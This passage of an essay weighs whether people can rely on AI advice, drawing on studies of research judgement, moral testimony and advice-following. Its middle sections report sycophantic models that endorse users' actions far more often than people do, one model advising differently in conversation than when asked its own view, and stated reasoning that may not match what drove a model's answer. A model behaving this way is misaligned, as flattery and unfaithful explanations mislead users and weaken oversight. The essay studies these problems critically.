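Models do much worse at judging research. TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measures how often a model agrees with experts about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human judges. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about nineteen times in twenty, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

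Astra is far better at mathematics than the models from August, but whatever TASTE measures has not improved. TASTE may not measure good judgement, though. The experts' choices are opinions, and nobody carried out all the proposals to see which succeeded, so a model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right.

Feedback plausibly explains the difference between the two tests. Developers can check thousands of forecasts against outcomes within months and keep the methods that work. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good, and rejected proposals are usually never carried out. If this explanation is correct, good forecasts are weak evidence of how well a model would advise the unemployed man of 31. His question is more like the research proposals, because he will only ever see the outcome of the option he chose.

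### How philosophers judge machine philosophy

Philosophy has the same difficulty with marking, and philosophers now have a practical reason to care. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, writes that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles and that some have been flooded with AI-generated submissions. He also notes two attempts in September to assess AI's abilities, a writing contest and a study of its philosophical skills. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, calls the quality of many submissions dubious but still expects AI systems to drive a significant share of philosophical research.

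Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers in 2024, who did not consider language models useful for critical thinking. The models seemed to have no stable views of their own and no curiosity. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the results of a longer study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The scholars gave interviews about AI and rated philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them.

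In the interviews, the scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally objected on principle that real philosophy requires understanding, a body and responsibility for what one says. As they grew more familiar with AI's formal competence, they drew the boundaries of "genuinely philosophical thinking" more sharply, though they did not come to think less of its work. Yet in the blind ratings they credited AI answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

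Yibo Meng and colleagues say that the scholars failed to update their beliefs as the systems improved. That may be a little harsh. Someone can admire an answer and still deny that whatever produced it was philosophising, just as one can admire a chess program's sacrifice without thinking the program brave. The scholars were inconsistent only if they also held that originality of this kind is a mark of philosophical thought. The study's 16 participants are also too few to establish how common the pattern is.

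Some philosophers object to machine philosophy however good the answers are. Kaufman (2026) criticises colleagues who think conclusions are what matter in philosophical research. Weinberg has similar doubts about Pensatura, a system Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building. Pensatura records each argument's premises, how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and the objections to the argument, and it uses Lean to check the arguments it can formalise. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) wants the system to supply philosophical judgement quickly enough for people to use in important decisions, such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give a research system.

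If philosophy is valuable partly for what it does for the person thinking, Pensatura can't supply that part of its value, just as a machine's proof couldn't have taught the young Gowers about cubes. But an official with a Friday deadline mostly needs a sound answer. Whether Pensatura's answers are sound is a separate question, and Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success.

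The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes being able to philosophise well from being disposed to, and any such test should respect that distinction. A barrister may see every flaw in her own side's case and never mention one in court. Similarly, a model might find the fatal objection to your argument when you ask for objections, but praise the argument when you seem proud of it. A contest that asks for the model's best essay measures only its ability. To learn about its disposition, a tester could submit the same flawed argument twice, once as the user's own cherished theory and once as a rival's, and compare the replies.

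### Do critics keep raising the standard?

Weinberg suggests that the 16 scholars may simply have been raising the standard after it had been met, though he allows that they may also have been thinking harder about what philosophy is. People make the same accusation throughout the debate about machine minds. Critics once said no machine could hold a conversation, and later said that conversation was not enough.

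Raising a standard is reasonable when someone can explain how a system might meet the old one without having the quality it was supposed to indicate. Kilov and colleagues pointed out that published dilemmas come with the relevant details already picked out, so a model doesn't have to notice them itself. They wrote cases without that help and gave the same cases to people. The models could have passed, and three of the six did about as well as the people. Critics would have had a better complaint if the researchers had only looked for a task at which people still did better, without saying why it mattered more than the last one.

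The principled objection in the interviews is different, because no test result could count for or against it. If only a being with a body can philosophise, a better essay from a machine doesn't show that it can. That view might be correct, and people who hold it don't have to give it up when the essays improve. But they also can't treat a machine's bad essays as evidence that it can't philosophise.

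Defenders of language models also change standards. Zhu and Lazar rewrote nearly half of a marking scheme after models did badly on it. They had a fair reason, since the points they rewrote broke a rule that the test's designers had set for themselves. But their case would be stronger if philosophers who didn't know the scores had chosen which points to rewrite.

We should also be willing to apply any new standard to people. If competence requires that the reasons someone gives are always the ones they acted on, then most sensible people lack it, as did the shoppers who chose between identical stockings.

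The accusation of goalpost-moving would be easier to settle if people committed to their criteria in advance. Researchers starting another three-year study could ask each philosopher what a machine would have to write to change their mind, seal the answers, and open them at the end.

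## Should anyone rely on advice from a machine that may not understand it?

People already seek advice from AI models, though philosophers have not agreed on a test of good judgement. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* cites an Anthropic report on conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. Of these conversations, 27 per cent were about health, 26 per cent about careers, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about personal finance. Some users told Claude that they couldn't afford professional help, so their alternative may be no adviser.

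### Relying on a rope and trusting a hand

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from reliance because someone you trust can betray you. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they had only been relying on him.

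The philosopher Alberto Giubilini applies a similar distinction to AI, using an example from Richard Holton. Suppose you are climbing a rock and can get to the top by grabbing a rope or taking a friend's hand, and you think the two are equally reliable. You may get hurt if the rope slips, but only the friend can let you down, by not making the effort. Giubilini thinks that feeling let down makes sense only towards someone we can hold responsible. If AI is just a tool, we can rely on it or not, but we can neither trust nor distrust it. He thinks people who say they trust their cars are treating them as slightly human.

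Someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's mortgage advice doesn't have to answer the hard question of whether AI is just a tool. They need only a good enough chance that the advice is right. Climbers can work out whether a rope will hold from its strength and their own weight, but a chatbot comes with no comparable figure, so its users have to estimate the chance another way.

### Does a good record make understanding irrelevant?

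A thermometer understands nothing about heat, but we have reason enough to rely on it because it has shown the right temperature many times. If a chatbot's advice has usually been right, perhaps we can rely on it too, whether or not it understands what it says. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar about AI systems that serve purely as tools, for which performance may matter most and understanding is only a means to it. They think we may want more from a system that acts as a therapist or a companion.

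The usual reply is that a track record covers only the kinds of cases it includes, whereas an adviser who understands the subject should also do well with other kinds.

Imagine two advisers, with invented figures. Both are right in 95 per cent of familiar cases. In unfamiliar cases, the adviser who understands the subject is right 85 per cent of the time and the other only 40 per cent. If 5 per cent of all cases are unfamiliar, the first adviser's overall score is

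0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 85% = 94.5%

The other scores work out in the same way:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Adviser who understands | Adviser who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5% | 92.25% |
| 50% | 90% | 67.5% |

As long as unfamiliar cases are rare, hardly anyone would notice the difference between the advisers. Over 100 cases, the first would typically get 94 or 95 right and the second 92, and luck could easily produce or hide a gap that small. A record of only 20 unfamiliar cases would be much more informative, because the first adviser would typically get 17 right and the second 8.

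The figures are based on the assumption that understanding helps in unfamiliar cases. The networks that learned to find routes across Manhattan provide some evidence for this. The network with a poor internal map had a nearly perfect record until researchers forced it to take detours, which the network with a good map handled far better.

If a model has done well on enough unfamiliar cases of the right kind, its users have little need to know whether it understands. But they usually can't tell whether their case is unfamiliar to the model. A man who has lost his job may think his situation is unique when the training text contains thousands like it. Or he may think it is ordinary when one detail, such as a visa that depends on the job, makes the usual advice disastrous.

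We can rely on an instrument that understands nothing partly because other people understand the instrument. Makers of mercury thermometers, for example, know that mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so they end the scale above that temperature. Nobody yet knows how to mark the limits within which a language model is reliable.

### Why good reasons prove less when they come from a model

People often find out whether a question is beyond a human adviser by asking for the adviser's reasons. This works because it is hard to give good reasons for advice on a subject you don't understand.

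Suppose you have no idea whether a financial adviser knows about pensions, so you put the chance at 50 per cent. Advisers who know the subject give convincing reasons 90 per cent of the time, and bluffers manage it 20 per cent of the time. If this adviser's reasons convince you, the chance that he knows the subject rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

If a model writes convincing reasons 90 per cent of the time whether or not it understands pensions, 0.9 replaces 0.2 in the calculation and the answer is 50 per cent, the same as your starting estimate. Even if the model's reasons match the human adviser's word for word, they are not evidence that it understands. The experiments on reasoning traces found that the stated reasons may not even be the ones that produced the advice.

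Real models are probably less extreme than this, because a confused answer sometimes comes with confused reasons. But Freire and colleagues argue that language models have disrupted the link people normally draw between using language well and being able to think. They add that knowing you are talking to a machine may not stop you from responding as if it had a mind.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the home pages of 2,286 news sites and asked which sites were reliable. They compared the answers with expert ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation that judges such sites against explicit standards. The models correctly identified between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35 per cent of them. Reliable sites that leaned to the right were the most likely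 to be misjudged.

The researchers also gave the models only the web address. On a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of their success therefore didn't require reading the page. Loru and colleagues use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces checking.

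Judging a newspaper by its name can be reasonable. A librarian could tell you whether a famous one was reliable without opening it. But this works only if the adviser knows the name and the paper hasn't changed. If a new owner filled a respected local paper with invented stories, its name would still suggest that it was reliable.

One of the people who coined the term draws a much broader contrast in *Scientific American*: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The experiment gives this claim less support. Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers assess Italian news sites by following the same steps as a system built on Gemini, and the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Both the volunteers and the system usually ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. Loru and colleagues suggest that the volunteers chose it by deliberating and the system from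 patterns learned in training, but they recorded only what each chose, not how.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models form beliefs or models of the world at all. But researchers found a representation of the game board inside Othello-GPT, which is evidence that this kind of network can form a model of the world. The paper also warns of "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". That warning could be right even if the paper's theory is wrong, because readers can accept an answer without judging it whether or not the model understood it.

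### Advisers that take your side

Convincing reasons do more harm if they tend to support whatever the user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 forum posts in which the writer described a quarrel and readers voted that the writer was at fault. The models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

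To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 800 participants discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted its ability and integrity more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Participants often called flattering models "objective" or "fair". In a separate experiment with imaginary quarrels, people rated a reply lower if they believed it came from a machine, but it influenced them just as much.

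These experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model persuading people to apologise. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 quarrels, and an adviser who always blames you is no better than one who never does. But the researchers chose which side the model would take before giving it any details of the quarrel, so the participants' view of their own behaviour shifted with advice that didn't depend on the facts.

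Maier and colleagues doubted the comparison with people because most of the human replies came from Reddit, where users expect an argument. (Cheng and colleagues report that their forum results held up when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.) To make a fairer comparison, Maier and colleagues gave participants a chance of winning £97 and had them decide how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The model affirmed the person's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers.

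When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Asking for the model's own view would therefore have been a very misleading test of the advice it gave people.

### How often people do what the machine suggests

Flattery also makes it hard to measure how much people follow AI advice, because when an AI endorses what someone already planned to do, their doing it doesn't show that the advice influenced them.

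The largest study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), involved 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of this group said they had followed its advice. Even among those who rated their problems as the most serious, 62 per cent said they had. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the overall figure slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

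In a control group that had only chatted with the model about hobbies and interests, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed its advice. The effect of asking about a real problem is therefore closer to 16 percentage points than to 75. People who asked about a real problem also reported no higher well-being at the follow-up than the hobby group, though one twenty-minute conversation is a weak test of whether good advice can improve a life. The advice doesn't seem to have been dangerous, since the researchers judged only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages potentially harmful and had blocked those.

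Experiments that recorded people's choices, and not just their reports of them, found much less influence. In Maier and colleagues' study, average donations ranged from £25.80 after talking to the model to £30.40 without advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after seeing an AI recommendation. Adding reasons to the recommendation had no detectable effect on how closely their final portfolios matched it. Their first choice predicted their final one far better.

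Bad reasons may affect whether people take advice more than good reasons do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. Rejecting badly argued advice gives people some protection, but not against advice that is fluent and wrong.

### Taking someone else's word about right and wrong

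Some philosophers think moral advice is a special case, and that you shouldn't simply take anyone's word on a moral question, however reliable they are. Alison Hills defends this view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor knows the friend is reliable and believes her.

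Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain the verdict in her own words and to reach the right verdict in similar cases. Suppose someone offers her oysters. If the reason for not eating meat is that animals suffer, oysters may be fine, but Eleanor doesn't know the reason. Hills thinks we need moral understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify ourselves to other people.

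David Enoch gave the opposing case in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose you might be about to wrong somebody, and you know a friend is more likely than you to judge the matter correctly. If you insist on following your own judgement, you increase the risk of wronging that person, and your moral growth is a poor excuse for that. Paulina Sliwa points out in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that we often ask friends what to do because we suspect our own judgement is biased, which seems sensible and even admirable.

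Both sides can be right about Eleanor. If she has no time to think at dinner tonight, she should probably act on her friend's verdict, but she would still be better off if she later worked out why it was correct.

If Eleanor had asked a chatbot instead of her friend and stopped at the verdict, she would have lacked moral understanding to the same extent. The source matters when she asks further questions. If her friend understands the matter, the friend can answer a question about oysters from the same understanding that produced the verdict. A chatbot will answer too, and Eleanor might learn a great deal from it, just as people learn from books, which have no understanding. But the author of a good book understood the subject, whereas Eleanor can't assume that anybody understood the chatbot's explanation before it reached her, so she has more reason to check it.

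Enoch's argument is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because it requires some reason to think that the adviser is the better judge. Eleanor has such a reason, because she has watched her friend deal with people for years. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether models notice what matters in a moral problem, and they disagree about how to score the answers. A more specific reason for caution is that the models Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with people whom everyone else thought were in the wrong, who most need a better judge than themselves.

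Hills doesn't object to treating advice as an argument and accepting it only if it is sound. Chatbots are well suited to this because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who or what produced it. A man who has fallen out with his brother could ask a chatbot for the best case his brother might make, then decide whether it was fair. He would have to ask, because the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

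This only works if the man can tell a good argument from one that just sounds good. It also protects him better from false claims than from omissions. He can check every point in the reply, but he won't notice that it leaves out the money his brother once lent him if he has forgotten the loan himself.

### Advice you can check and advice you can't

For some advice, checking can completely replace the adviser's understanding, as when software verifies a proof. Relying on checks is a little less safe for code, because a program can pass all its tests and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. The user therefore needs someone who understands what the program has to do.

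Forecasts can only be checked later, and a pension plan may take forty years to succeed or fail. Simulation can shorten the wait. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, put these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the lives of people who followed the replies. Such a simulation can reveal advice that would leave people poor in old age, as long as its assumptions about wages and markets are sound.

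Slow results also make a track record less useful. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time we learn how good a model's long-term advice was, nobody will be using that model. Its successor may be better, but the record covers only the old model. A human adviser also changes over forty years, but usually gradually.

People don't agree on what would count as success for advice about how to live. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being, a reasonable choice. But a woman who gives up a job she loves to look after her father may be less happy for years and still think, with good reason, that she did the right thing. An adviser's understanding would be most valuable for this kind of advice, because neither checking the advice nor looking at the adviser's record can replace it.

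Most questions about how to live contain smaller questions whose answers people can check. The unemployed man of 31 could look up what it costs to qualify as a fitness instructor and ask local gyms whether they are hiring. A chatbot could give him a useful list of things to find out. He has better evidence than the chatbot does about whether he wants that life and whether his old friends would be glad to hear from him.

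### Who answers for bad advice?

A model can't pay compensation or lose its licence, so when its advice does harm, someone else has to take responsibility. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral, and it told him he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

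Professionals have also been penalized for passing on a model's mistakes. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

In each of these cases, a business or professional had used the model's words and could be held responsible for them. It is less clear who should be responsible when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about their marriage. The developer is the obvious candidate, since it decided how to train the model. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it brings users back, and that regulators could require tests for it before a model is released. Giubilini's climber can't feel betrayed by a rope, but he could feel betrayed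 by a manufacturer that knowingly sold him a weak one. Users can likewise trust or distrust a developer, even if they can only rely on its model.

Users are also responsible for what they do with the advice. If a man refuses to apologise to his brother because a chatbot took his side, his brother can still ask him why, and the chatbot's agreement does not justify his refusal.
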